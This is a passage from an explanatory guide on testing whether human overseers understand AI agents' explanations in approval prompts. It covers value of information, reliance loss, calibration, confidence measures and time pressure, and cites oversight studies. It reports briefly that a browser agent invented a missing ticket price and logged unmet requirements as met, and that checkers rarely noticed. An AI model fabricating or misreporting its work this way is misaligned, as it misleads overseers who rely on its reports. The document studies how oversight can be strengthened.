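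share recovered = (payoff with the explanation − payoff without information) ÷ (payoff with full information − payoff without information)

Suppose an overseer reads the agent's explanations of its checks, then approves 80% of the clear archives and 5% of the others. The clear archives add 0.8 × 6.2 = 4.96 per request, and the others subtract 0.05 × 18.2 = 0.91. The net value is 4.05 per request, which is 65% of the value of the agent's evidence and 51% of the value of perfect information.

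The 65% measures how well the agent's knowledge reached the overseer. The 51% also reflects the weakness of the check, which captures only 78% of the value of perfect information. A company that saw only the lower figure might rewrite its explanations, even though improving the check would help nearly as much.

To recover the full 6.2, the overseer also has to know how reliable the check is. An overseer who thinks the check passes 40% of protected archives should refuse even the archives that pass, and so will recover nothing from an explanation that reports the result without the error rate.

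The value of information can't be negative for an ideal reasoner, who can always ignore a message. Real people may misread a message or give it too much or too little weight, so *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats this value as an upper limit. An overseer who finds every explanation convincing and always approves loses 12 per request. The explanations then recover −194% of the value of the agent's evidence, and the overseer would have done better to refuse without reading anything.

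### How much agreement leaves open

The overseer who earns 4.05 agrees 84% of the time with the informed decision, meaning the best answer given the check. Out of 1,000 requests, the overseer wrongly refuses 146 clear archives and wrongly approves about 14 others. Those 14 approvals lose 910 in total, about three-quarters of the 1,240 lost through the 146 refusals.

Another overseer could have the same 84% agreement and a very different payoff. The overseer would earn about 4.8 per request if all the disagreements were refusals of clear archives, but would lose about 4.6 if they were all approvals of archives that had failed the check. Both figures assume that the overseer can't tell apart archives with the same result. Someone who approves everything agrees with the informed decision 73% of the time and loses 12 per request, while someone who refuses everything agrees only 27% of the time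 and loses nothing.

A tester who has measured the two approval rates can convert them into a payoff:

payoff per request = share of good requests × gain × legitimate approval rate − share of bad requests × loss × unsafe approval rate

Hossain and colleagues measured how often people approved requests on four screens. With the archive's payoffs and 20% of requests unsafe, people approving at those rates would lose 3.7 per request with the short description and gain 2.0 with the screen organised by consequence. That gain is a quarter of the value of perfect information. Both figures assume that people would approve at the same rates as in the study, where half the requests were unsafe.

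### Approving too little or approving the wrong requests

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers people who have their own answer, see an AI's recommendation and choose between the two. It divides the lost value into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. The distinction resembles the one between readiness to approve and d′, but both losses are measured in units of payoff.

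To separate them, the researchers calculate what an ideal reasoner would earn if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The overseer in the example approves 59.75% of requests, and the best policy approves 73%. An ideal reasoner limited to approving 59.75% would choose only clear archives and earn 5.07.

- Reliance loss: 6.2 − 5.07 = 1.13, or 18% of the value at stake.
- Discrimination loss: 5.07 − 4.05 = 1.02, or 17% of the value at stake.

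These two losses account for the 35% that the overseer failed to recover. Telling the overseer that the check is very reliable might reduce the reliance loss. Reducing the discrimination loss would require a different change, such as making each check's result harder to misread.

Measuring losses in payoff also avoids false alarms. If a person and an AI are equally good at a task and neither has information the other lacks, how often the person follows the AI doesn't affect the payoff. A measure based only on how often the person follows the AI might still indicate a serious problem.

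The method has been used to reanalyze earlier experiments. Bansal and colleagues had found that people answering questions from the law school admission test followed an AI too readily when it gave explanations. In the reanalysis, people did rely on the AI too much, but nearly all the lost value came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In the hotel review task, people who saw the model's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw highlighted words, but a smaller discrimination loss. Knowing how often the model was right seems to have helped them decide when to follow it.

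### Three values of an explanation

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues define three quantities, of which the behavioural value described earlier is the last.

The *theoretic value* is how much an ideal reasoner would gain by making the decision with all the data about a case instead of none. It depends only on the decision and the data, so it is the same for every explanation. If it is small, no explanation of those data can help much.

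The *human-complementary value* is what the data would add for an ideal reasoner who already knew what people decide without the explanation. Suppose overseers recognise some folder names and, without any explanation, approve 40% of unprotected archives and 1% of protected ones. They already earn 0.8 × 0.4 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.01 × 100 = 3, so perfect information could add at most 5.

Measuring the *behavioural value* requires an experiment. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman recommends estimating the other two values first. If either is low, the experiment is unlikely to show a benefit, and we would learn little about the explanation from the result.

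The behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value if people do very badly without the explanation. Suppose overseers approve a random 30% of prompts that lack an explanation and lose 3.6 per request. An explanation that raises their payoff to 4.05 has a behavioural value of 7.65, more than the agent's evidence is worth. But 3.6 of that gain could have come from a notice telling them to refuse unexplained deletions, with no information about any archive. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of a badly designed task. The tester can avoid the problem when calculating the share recovered by using the best choice without information as the baseline, which here earns 0.

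### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing, and an overseer can

Guo and colleagues' proof that explanations are worthless to an ideal reasoner covers explanations computed from the case and the AI's prediction. It relies on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. If someone can produce one message from another without learning anything more about the state of the world, the new message can't be worth more than the original, whatever the payoffs are.

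1. A fixed procedure computes the explanation from the case and the prediction.
2. Anyone who has the case and the prediction can therefore produce the explanation, so adding it can't raise their value.
3. Anyone who has all three can discard the explanation, so the case and the prediction alone can't be worth more than all three.
4. The two sets of information are therefore worth the same, and the explanation adds nothing.

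Real readers can still gain, as when a highlighted region draws a doctor's attention to a shadow she had overlooked on an X-ray.

The second step fails for a deference query because the overseer doesn't have the full case. An ideal reasoner who had read every file and regulation could predict the result of the agent's check, so they would learn nothing from it. For an overseer who has seen only a folder's name, the result changes the chance that the law protects the archive from 20% to either 1.4% or 70%. Even an ideally rational overseer with only that name would gain 6.2 from learning the result.

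Blackwell's theorem still limits how much value an explanation can recover. The agent produces the explanation from its evidence, so the explanation can't carry more information about the archive than the evidence does. An overseer can exceed this limit only by adding something the agent doesn't know, such as the lawsuit over the harbour project. The full information in the denominator should therefore include the overseer's knowledge, as the informed reference decision does. Otherwise an overseer could recover more than 100% of the value.

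Guo and colleagues also split the theoretic value into an *independent* part, which the explanation conveys by itself, and a *contextual* part, which the reader still has to extract from the case. Their example is whether to perform a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary one and 0.5 for doing none. The patient data added about 0.12 to an ideal reasoner's payoff, roughly a quarter of what the reasoner would get without them. Two methods that highlighted influential features and two that showed similar patients each conveyed only a small part of that value by themselves. A doctor could still get the rest from the patient's data, but an overseer who can't see the data has only the independent part.

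### What the measures found in experiments

In the hotel review task, showing people two similar reviews raised accuracy by 0.08, compared with 0.07 for random highlights and 0.10 for real ones. People's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the value in the text, and the real highlights recovered roughly another fifth.

By contrast, when people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative, four kinds of explanation, including some that experts wrote, changed accuracy by between −0.02 and +0.01. People could already judge the reviews well, and the explanations had almost no human-complementary value. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted that the explanations would not help. They made the calculation after the experiment, so the case illustrates the method but does not test it.

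In their third task, an audit, they trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, and the judge had to decide which model had written a piece of text. The explanations listed the one to five most important features a sparse autoencoder found in the model. Three features were enough to give an ideal reasoner nearly all the available value, but the judge's accuracy rose by only 0.02 with three features and 0.04 with five.

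The judge was another language model, Qwen3-14B, which stood in for a human and had also written the feature descriptions. The gap shows that a reader can miss an answer that the explanation contains, but a human auditor might have found more or less than Qwen3-14B did.

Explanations may help more if they focus on the information people lack. SHAP, a common explanation method, scores each feature of a case by its contribution to the AI's prediction. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted it to score each feature by its contribution to the information missing from people's own decisions. In an experiment, crowdworkers made fewer errors with both sets of scores than with the ordinary SHAP scores alone. Similarly, a deference query could emphasise the archive's legal status, which the overseer doesn't know, over its name and age, which are already on the screen.

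Larger reviews have reached mixed conclusions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. People helped by an AI outperformed people working alone by 0.62 standard deviations when the AI gave an explanation and by 0.65 when it didn't. The difference between the two is well within the margin of error.

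The same researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review that AI agents keep up to date. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, and this time improvements over people working alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation. One possible reason is that a language model can tell people facts they don't have, while most older explanation methods only pointed to parts of a case that people could already see. But the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, and the researchers describe the comparison as exploratory. Neither review isolates the value of an explanation, because people who worked alone lacked the AI's recommendation as well as its explanation.

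Both reviews also found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The same happens in the archive example, where an agent that followed its own check would earn 6.2, but the overseer reduces this to 4.05. On these figures, the company should keep the overseer only if it has reasons the example leaves out, such as doubts about whether the agent reports its checks honestly.

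### When nobody knows the payoffs

All these calculations need payoffs, and few companies could say whether an unlawful deletion is 10 or 30 times as bad as a lawful one is good. The choice greatly changes the score, as the table shows for one overseer whose approval rates stay the same while the loss varies.

| Loss from an unlawful deletion | Best payoff without information | Best payoff with the agent's evidence | Overseer's payoff | Share of the evidence's value recovered |
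|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 5.6 | −34% |
| 20 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 48% |
| 100 | 0 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 65% |
| 300 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 13% |
| 500 | 0 | 2.2 | −3.0 | −134% |

If the loss from a wrong approval is small, the overseer refuses too many archives, and if it is large, the few wrong approvals cancel the gains. A sensible overseer would adjust to the payoffs, so testers should tell overseers the payoffs before the test.

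A company that can't give a single figure for the loss can often give a range. If the loss is between 50 and 150, this overseer recovers between 56% and 74% of the value of the evidence, and the tester can report 56% as a minimum.

Guo and colleagues propose a more general version of this analysis. With two possible states, the best choice between two answers depends on whether the probability of one state is above or below a threshold, such as the 9% chance of legal protection below which the overseer should approve. They calculate the value of the information at every threshold from 0 to 1 and take the lowest value. If one explanation is at least as valuable as another at every threshold, an ideal reasoner would do at least as well with it in any decision about the same states. The tester can then rank the two without knowing the payoffs.

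Many pairs can't be ranked this way, because each explanation is better at some thresholds. The minimum over all thresholds can also be uninformative. If the loss from an unlawful deletion were below about 4, the overseer should approve even archives that failed the check, and if it were above 720, the overseer should refuse even the clear ones. The agent's evidence is worth 0 in both cases, so it is better to take the minimum over a range the company considers realistic.

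Payoffs can also omit something that matters. A reader of Hullman's post imagines an AI that correctly advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. The AI explains that the department mistreats women, and she enrols in protest. The explanation made her decision worse as measured by regret, but it gave her information she cared about. Hullman agrees that a full account of explanations should cover cases where the decision problem is misspecified. For deference queries, a tester can ask overseers why they didn't choose the best answer, and revise the payoffs if the overseers mention a consequence that the company also cares about.

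The share recovered depends on the probabilities as well as the payoffs. If the law protected only 1% of archives, the best choice without information would be to approve them all. Approving would still be the best choice for archives that failed the check, since most of them would be unprotected, so the agent's evidence would be worth nothing. A share measured on a test in which 20% of the archives are protected therefore doesn't apply to a company where 1% are.

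### Rare disasters

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that rare errors can be extremely harmful in areas such as radiology and bail decisions, and suggest measures that include the expected harm from each kind of error. The share recovered is such a measure, but a few disastrous errors can determine the result.

The overseer in the example wrongly approves the deletion of a protected archive in 1.75% of requests and recovers 65% of the value of the agent's evidence. A test with 100 requests has a 17% chance of including no such mistake, which would make the share recovered appear to be about 95%. It has a 10% chance of including four or more, which would make the share appear to be about 27% or lower.

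A tester can get a more precise estimate by including more protected archives than occur in practice, measuring the two approval rates separately, and combining them with the formula above at the realistic proportions. With 50 archives of each kind, the estimate is about as precise as one from 240 ordinary requests. The drawback, as with planted errors in general, is that people may become more careful when bad requests are common.

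For the worst outcomes, even the best explanation of the evidence may not be enough. The check passes 5% of protected archives, so the threshold of 720 applies however well the overseer understands the check. If an unlawful deletion would cost 10,000, the company needs a better check or a backup.

### Benchmarks that know too much

The message in the archive example has only two possible values, so it is easy to calculate what an ideal reasoner would earn. Real evidence consists of long documents, and no two cases are the same. If a tester estimates the probabilities from 300 past archives, each with its own list of files, then each list appears only once, next to its outcome. A program could look up a list and report whether the law protected that archive, even if the lists contained no clue about it. The ideal reasoner would then seem to earn the full 8, and overseers would seem to have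 missed value that the lists didn't contain.

Guo and colleagues deal with this *overfitting* by sorting similar cases into groups. They estimate the probabilities for each group from one part of the data, check the resulting decisions on the rest, and reject any grouping whose decisions do noticeably better on the first part. Because grouping discards details, this method may underestimate the value of the evidence, and people who see the original documents could even outperform the benchmark.

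The 2024 framework therefore uses both calculations, with the overfitted one as an upper limit and the grouped one as a lower limit. If the limits for the archive were 8 and 5, an overseer who earned 4.05 would have recovered between 51% and 81% of the value. The researchers used the upper limit for their main results about reliance, which could exaggerate the discrimination loss, but their conclusions also held with the lower limit.

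A tester can also replace the ideal reasoner with people. If overseers who have read all the files earn 5.5 per request, an overseer who earns 4.05 from the explanation has recovered 74% of what the files gave the informed overseers. This benchmark needs no statistical model, and people can reach it. It may be too low if the informed overseers also missed something.

### When little is at stake

The share recovered is a ratio, so small differences in payoff can change it a lot when its denominator, the value of the agent's evidence, is close to zero. In the first row of the table above, the evidence adds only 1.1 to the best payoff without information. The overseer falls short of that payoff by less than 0.4, but the share is −34%. At a loss of 4, the evidence is worth nothing, so the share is undefined.

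Averaging the shares of different kinds of request makes this worse. Suppose overseers gain 4 out of a possible 8 on archive deletions, but lose 0.2 on requests to rename a folder, where they could have gained 0.1. The shares are 50% and −200%, which average −75%. If both kinds are equally common, adding up the payoffs before dividing gives 3.8 out of 8.1, or 47%, a much fairer measure of how well the explanations worked. The tester should also report the 3.8 and the 8.1, because a company deciding whether better explanations are worth paying for needs to know how much value is left to recover.

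## Whether the overseer knows how well they have understood

An overseer who realises that they haven't understood a request doesn't have to guess. They can refuse, ask the agent for more information or call someone who knows. Suppose a records expert can always tell whether the law protects an archive, and each consultation costs 2. If the overseer puts the chance of legal protection at *p*, the average value of each choice is:

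- approving: 10 − 110*p*
- refusing: 0
- calling the expert: 8 − 10*p*

Calling the expert is best whenever *p* is between 2% and 80%. Suppose the evidence supports an estimate of 5%, but the overseer is overconfident and estimates 1%. They will approve and earn 4.5 on average, when calling the expert would have earned 7.5. Approving is still better than refusing at 5%, so a test that offered only those two answers would not detect the overconfidence.

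### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Someone who reports 75% confidence on many answers is well calibrated if 75% of those answers are right (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). People are overconfident if their confidence exceeds their accuracy and underconfident if it falls short. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps.

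The *Brier score* measures confidence one answer at a time. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

The score is the average squared difference between the overseer's confidence in each answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Suppose an overseer answers four requests with confidence of 90%, 90%, 60% and 60%, and only the last answer is wrong. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.01, 0.16 and 0.36, so the score is 0.135. An overseer who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25, regardless of how many answers are correct.

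Overseers get the best Brier score on average, which is the lowest, by honestly stating how likely they think they are to be right. An overseer with a 70% chance of being right will score 0.21 on average by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying 100%. Hossain and colleagues also reported Brier scores for the people who tested their four approval screens.

### Being more confident when right

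*Metacognitive sensitivity* is the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. One measure is the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 if the ratings contain no information about which answers are right, and 1 if every right answer has a higher rating than every wrong one.

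Imagine three overseers who each answer 100 requests and get 75 right.

| Overseer | Confidence and results | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75% on all 100 (75 right) | 0.50 | 0.188 |
| Ben | 90% on 50 (45 right), 60% on 50 (30 right) | 0.70 | 0.165 |
| Cleo | 99% on 50 (45 right), 95% on 50 (30 right) | 0.70 | 0.230 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't indicate which answers to check. Ben is equally well calibrated, and if he sends an expert the 50 requests he is less sure of, the expert will catch 20 of his 25 mistakes. Ana could only pick 50 at random, so the expert would catch 12 or 13 of her mistakes. Cleo's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones as well as Ben's does, but she is so overconfident that she might never call the expert.

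A company that had kept records could correct for Cleo's overconfidence by treating her 95% as 60%. No such correction would help with Ana, who gives every answer the same rating. Yet Cleo has the worst Brier score of the three, because the score combines calibration and sensitivity in one number. Testers should therefore report calibration and sensitivity separately, alongside the Brier score.

### Does good calibration mean that the explanation worked?

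Good calibration doesn't show that an explanation worked, because an overseer can be well calibrated without having learned anything. Suppose half the requests in a test are bad, and an overseer who understands none of them flips a coin to judge each one and reports 50% confidence. They will be right about half the time, so they are well calibrated.

An overseer can also be calibrated by knowing only how common legal protection is. If the law protects 20% of archives and the overseer estimates a 20% chance for every one, the Brier score is 0.16. That is better than the 0.25 from always estimating 50%, even though the overseer has learned nothing about any particular archive. If the agent explains the result of its check and how reliable the check is, the overseer can estimate 1.4% for clear archives and 70% for the others, which lowers the score to 0.066. Both sets of estimates are perfectly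 calibrated, so measuring calibration alone would miss the improvement.

Poor calibration also doesn't prove that an overseer has understood too little. An expert who is right 95% of the time but reports only 70% confidence is badly calibrated, although the explanation may have given them everything they needed. Their Brier score of 0.11 is still far better than the coin flipper's. Their underconfidence will lead them to make unnecessary calls or refuse safe deletions, but a clearer account of the archive may not fix it.

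If overseers are well calibrated, a company can take their confidence at face value, for example when setting how sure they must be to decide without the expert. To find out whether an explanation conveyed knowledge, the tester also has to compare overseers' accuracy with and without the explanation. An explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged may still be useful if it makes overseers realise that they are guessing and they can then call someone.

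### Confidence in answers from language models

In Hong and Roth's experiment, GPT-4's explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but barely more accurate. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of an explanation's length and wording. Its 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all old models now, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

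The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. This confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.60, so the explanations failed to convey much of the available information about which answers to trust.

A second experiment varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. People were more confident in answers with long explanations, which had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, than in answers with short ones of about 34 words. They were least confident when they saw only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements.

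Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and had a higher AUC, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the expertise to find the right answer themselves, but an overseer can refuse a doubtful request without that expertise.

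Some people respond to self-doubt by trusting the AI. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who were unsure whether they could solve a problem seemed the most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short summary of the AI's reasoning. So a tester who finds that overseers know they don't understand a problem well enough still has to check how they respond.

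People may also misjudge how well they did with an AI's help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI assistance raised scores by about 3 points, but people overestimated their scores by about 4. Feedback can change how people use such help. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fraction arithmetic, most of them with an AI assistant, then take a test without it. Between exercises, some of those with the assistant saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they asked for a complete answer and improved their test results.

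*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that people rated their understanding and trust higher when text written by a language model was added to visual explanations, but such ratings don't show whether an explanation worked.

### Checking a computer-using agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, mostly at Microsoft Research, of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that completes tasks by using a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

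In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary display, which lists its actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and made up an estimate, and only three participants noticed.

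The second study compared formats for summarizing the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Several people who accepted wrong answers wrote that the process looked reasonable. Each format was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

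For the third study, the researchers built a new display that ticked off requirements, listed assumptions and linked both to the evidence. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7. The counts and some of the averages below are calculated from the figures in the paper.

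| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Errors caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence in correct judgements | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Average confidence in wrong judgements | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Average confidence when missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors faster with the new display, but they didn't catch more errors. Accuracy rose slightly because people no longer rejected two right answers. A low confidence rating was a useful warning with the old display, because people were less confident when they were wrong, but with the new one they were at least as confident when wrong as when right.

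The researchers summarise the rise in confidence when people missed an error with *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of individual ratings:

g = (difference between the averages ÷ pooled standard deviation) × correction for small samples

The averages differ by 1.18 points. Dividing that by the pooled standard deviation of about 1.34 and multiplying by the correction of about 0.96 gives 0.85. By convention, anything above 0.8 is a large effect. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random rating from a missed error with the new display would be higher than one with the old display about 73% of the time.

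This estimate is very uncertain. It is based on 11 missed errors with each display, and its 95% interval runs from about zero to 1.88. Some participants must have given several of these 22 ratings, so the ratings contain less information than they would if each came from a different person. The estimate is also the largest of several the researchers calculated, and the largest of several noisy estimates is often too high. The study also can't rule out a real change in accuracy, since the interval for that effect runs from −0.52 to 0.94.

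The ratings also can't measure calibration, because a rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't specify how often the person should be right. Asking people for the probability that they are right, as a percentage, would solve this.

The ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the displays by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the agent had logged it as met, even if it wasn't. In an approval prompt, a green tick next to "Retention rules checked" could similarly reassure an overseer when the agent had checked the wrong rules.

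### What an explanation leaves unsaid

An overseer can understand everything in an explanation and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants read four kinds of explanation for a model that predicted the risk of chronic disease. For each, they saw two statements, only one of which could be judged from the explanation. They marked each statement "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation", and rated their confidence.

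One explanation ranked blood glucose, body mass index and other measurements by their overall importance to the model. Participants could use it to judge whether glucose was the most important measurement, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the ranking didn't show the direction of any effect.

"Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but people chose it less than twice on average. They did best on these four when the explanation described what would have changed the prediction, and even then only 39% answered correctly. People best understood the ranking and a chart of how two measurements affected the prediction, but these were also among the kinds of explanation most likely to mislead them about what it left out.

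Confidence was a helpful guide for statements that the explanation settled, since people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't. For the other statements, people who wrongly thought they could infer the answer were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four kinds of explanation. People who scored well on the settled statements did no better than other people on the rest.

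The same mistake is easy to make with the archive. An agent writes that nobody has opened it for six years and that the project has closed, and the overseer wrongly concludes that the agent checked the retention rules. The overseer might be very confident in this belief.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original procedure.

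1. Participants learn to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rate their understanding of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rate their understanding of the items again.

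People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain the items. The drop was about half a standard deviation, according to a later estimate based on two of the original experiments. People overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

One proposed reason people overestimate their understanding is that they mistake knowing what something does for knowing how it works. An overseer who knows what deleting a folder does may feel they understand a deletion request, even if they don't know how the storage system shares data between the archive and its backups. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they already know anything they could easily look up or ask an AI about.

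The drop in ratings is hard to interpret. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that after trying to explain how one device works, people also lowered their ratings for devices they hadn't explained. In a further experiment, with 327 people, some participants copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much as those of people who had explained something. Explaining an unrelated subject, such as snow instead of a zipper, also lowered ratings more than copying did.

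A lower rating therefore doesn't prove that someone has found a particular gap in their knowledge. They may have become more modest in general, or changed their rating because the experimenter asked twice.

### Probes for missing understanding

To find out whether overseers notice what an explanation leaves out, a tester can ask, "What would you still need to know to be sure?" Beforehand, the tester lists the facts the decision depends on and removes one, such as whether the agent checked for legal holds, from some of the explanations. The score is how often overseers name the missing fact. Some explanations should be complete, because otherwise an overseer could score well by always asking about legal holds.

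The open question may prompt overseers to look for gaps they would have missed at work. A tester can reduce this problem by collecting the overseer's decision first and by using statements like those of Xuan and colleagues, with "the explanation doesn't say" as one of the answers.

A paid option to abstain tests whether overseers act on their doubts. Suppose a right answer pays 10, a wrong answer pays nothing, and passing pays 7. To maximise average earnings, an overseer should pass whenever they are less than 70% confident. Ben would earn 450 by answering the 50 requests on which he is 90% confident and 350 by passing on the rest, for a total of 800. Ana and Cleo would answer everything and earn 750, because Ana can't tell which answers are doubtful, and Cleo can but is too confident in all of them to pass.

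The payment for passing has to suit the stakes, because at 5 none of the three would ever pass, and at 9.95 all of them always would. Some people also prefer a guaranteed payment to a gamble with a higher average payoff, so they will pass more often than their confidence warrants. Randomly assigning overseers to different explanations spreads these people across the groups. The tester should report both how many requests overseers answered and how accurate they were on those, because an overseer who answers only the two easiest requests can have a perfect record.

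Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues offered an unpaid version of this option in their second study, where participants could answer "Insufficient information to confirm". The researchers realised during the study that this was a reasonable answer for several tasks, and had to decide which ones before analysing the results. In a test of approval prompts, it would be better to decide which tasks these are before anyone takes part.

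Testers can also ask overseers to explain the request in their own words, a method that doctors and nurses call *teach-back*. For the archive, the overseer would describe what approving will do, why it is safe and what would make it unsafe. Because ratings of understanding can fall for reasons unrelated to the request, the tester should score the explanation against the facts of the case. Asking about a changed case afterward, such as the same archive with payroll records in it, helps detect overseers who are only repeating the agent's words.

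Explaining something can also help people learn it, as Meyers and colleagues note, so overseers who have to explain a request back during a test may make better decisions than they would at work. To measure the effect of the agent's explanation alone, the tester should record each decision and its confidence rating before asking for the teach-back. A company that wants to make teach-back part of its approval process can compare decisions made before and after the teach-back, with a control group that copies out an unrelated text instead.

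## Testing with little time, one attempt and no feedback

An overseer at work rarely has time for a teach-back, because the query interrupts another task and the agent is waiting for an answer. The same question may never come up again, and the overseer may never learn whether the answer was right. Most experiments differ on all of these points. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers spent about 20 minutes on each question, the people who checked Magentic-UI's work took about four minutes to catch an error, and neither group had other work to get back to. Undivided attention alone tends to make an explanation look more effective than it will be in use, as it did in the prediction tasks, where people had to read the explanation to do the task at all.

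### Thirty seconds or ten minutes

How well an explanation works depends on how long the overseer has to read it. A common model in psychology has accuracy stay at chance for a short delay, then rise quickly and level off. With two possible answers and chance at 50%, accuracy after *t* seconds (once the delay has passed) is:

accuracy = 50% + (ceiling − 50%) × (1 − e^(−(*t* − delay) ÷ τ))

The ceiling is the accuracy people would reach with unlimited time, and accuracy rises more slowly when τ is larger. In an example with invented figures, an agent can send either a one-line note about what is in the archive or a long explanation that lists the contents, quotes the regulations and describes each check.

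| | One-line note | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| τ | 10 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Ceiling | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy after 30 seconds | 68% | 53% |
| Accuracy after 10 minutes | 70% | 90% |

The curves cross at about 1 minute 43 seconds. A tester who allows ten minutes will recommend the long explanation, which is nearly useless to an overseer with half a minute.

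*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how long people take with different explanation formats. People made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and chose again. Compared with a suggestion alone, the second choice took 1.9 times as long when the AI highlighted the important features, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4 times as long with text. People took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice. An overseer already inclined to approve may therefore skim the explanation when a warning in it matters most.

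A tester can measure the curve by randomly assigning overseers to different deadlines. If overseers choose how long to take, they spend longer on requests they find hard, so their slow answers could be less accurate than their quick ones even if extra time helps.

### Time pressure and reliance

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to the aliens' symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It also gave a short explanation that people could check against the rules. The best medicine scored 1 and an acceptable but inferior one scored 0.5.

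In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a countdown and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. *Overreliance* here is the share of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations that people accepted.

| | Accuracy without / with timer | Seconds per alien without / with timer | Overreliance without / with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
| AI's advice comes first | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
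| Person answers first, then sees the advice | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

An approval prompt is most like the second row, because the overseer sees the proposal before forming a view. In that row, people accepted many more bad recommendations with the timer, but their average accuracy barely fell because the AI was usually right. Without a timer, the two ways of presenting the advice gave similar results, so an untimed test would have given no reason to prefer either.

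In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After working with the timer, they kept up the faster pace without it. A tester who puts the same people through both conditions will therefore underestimate the effect of time pressure, so separate groups are better.

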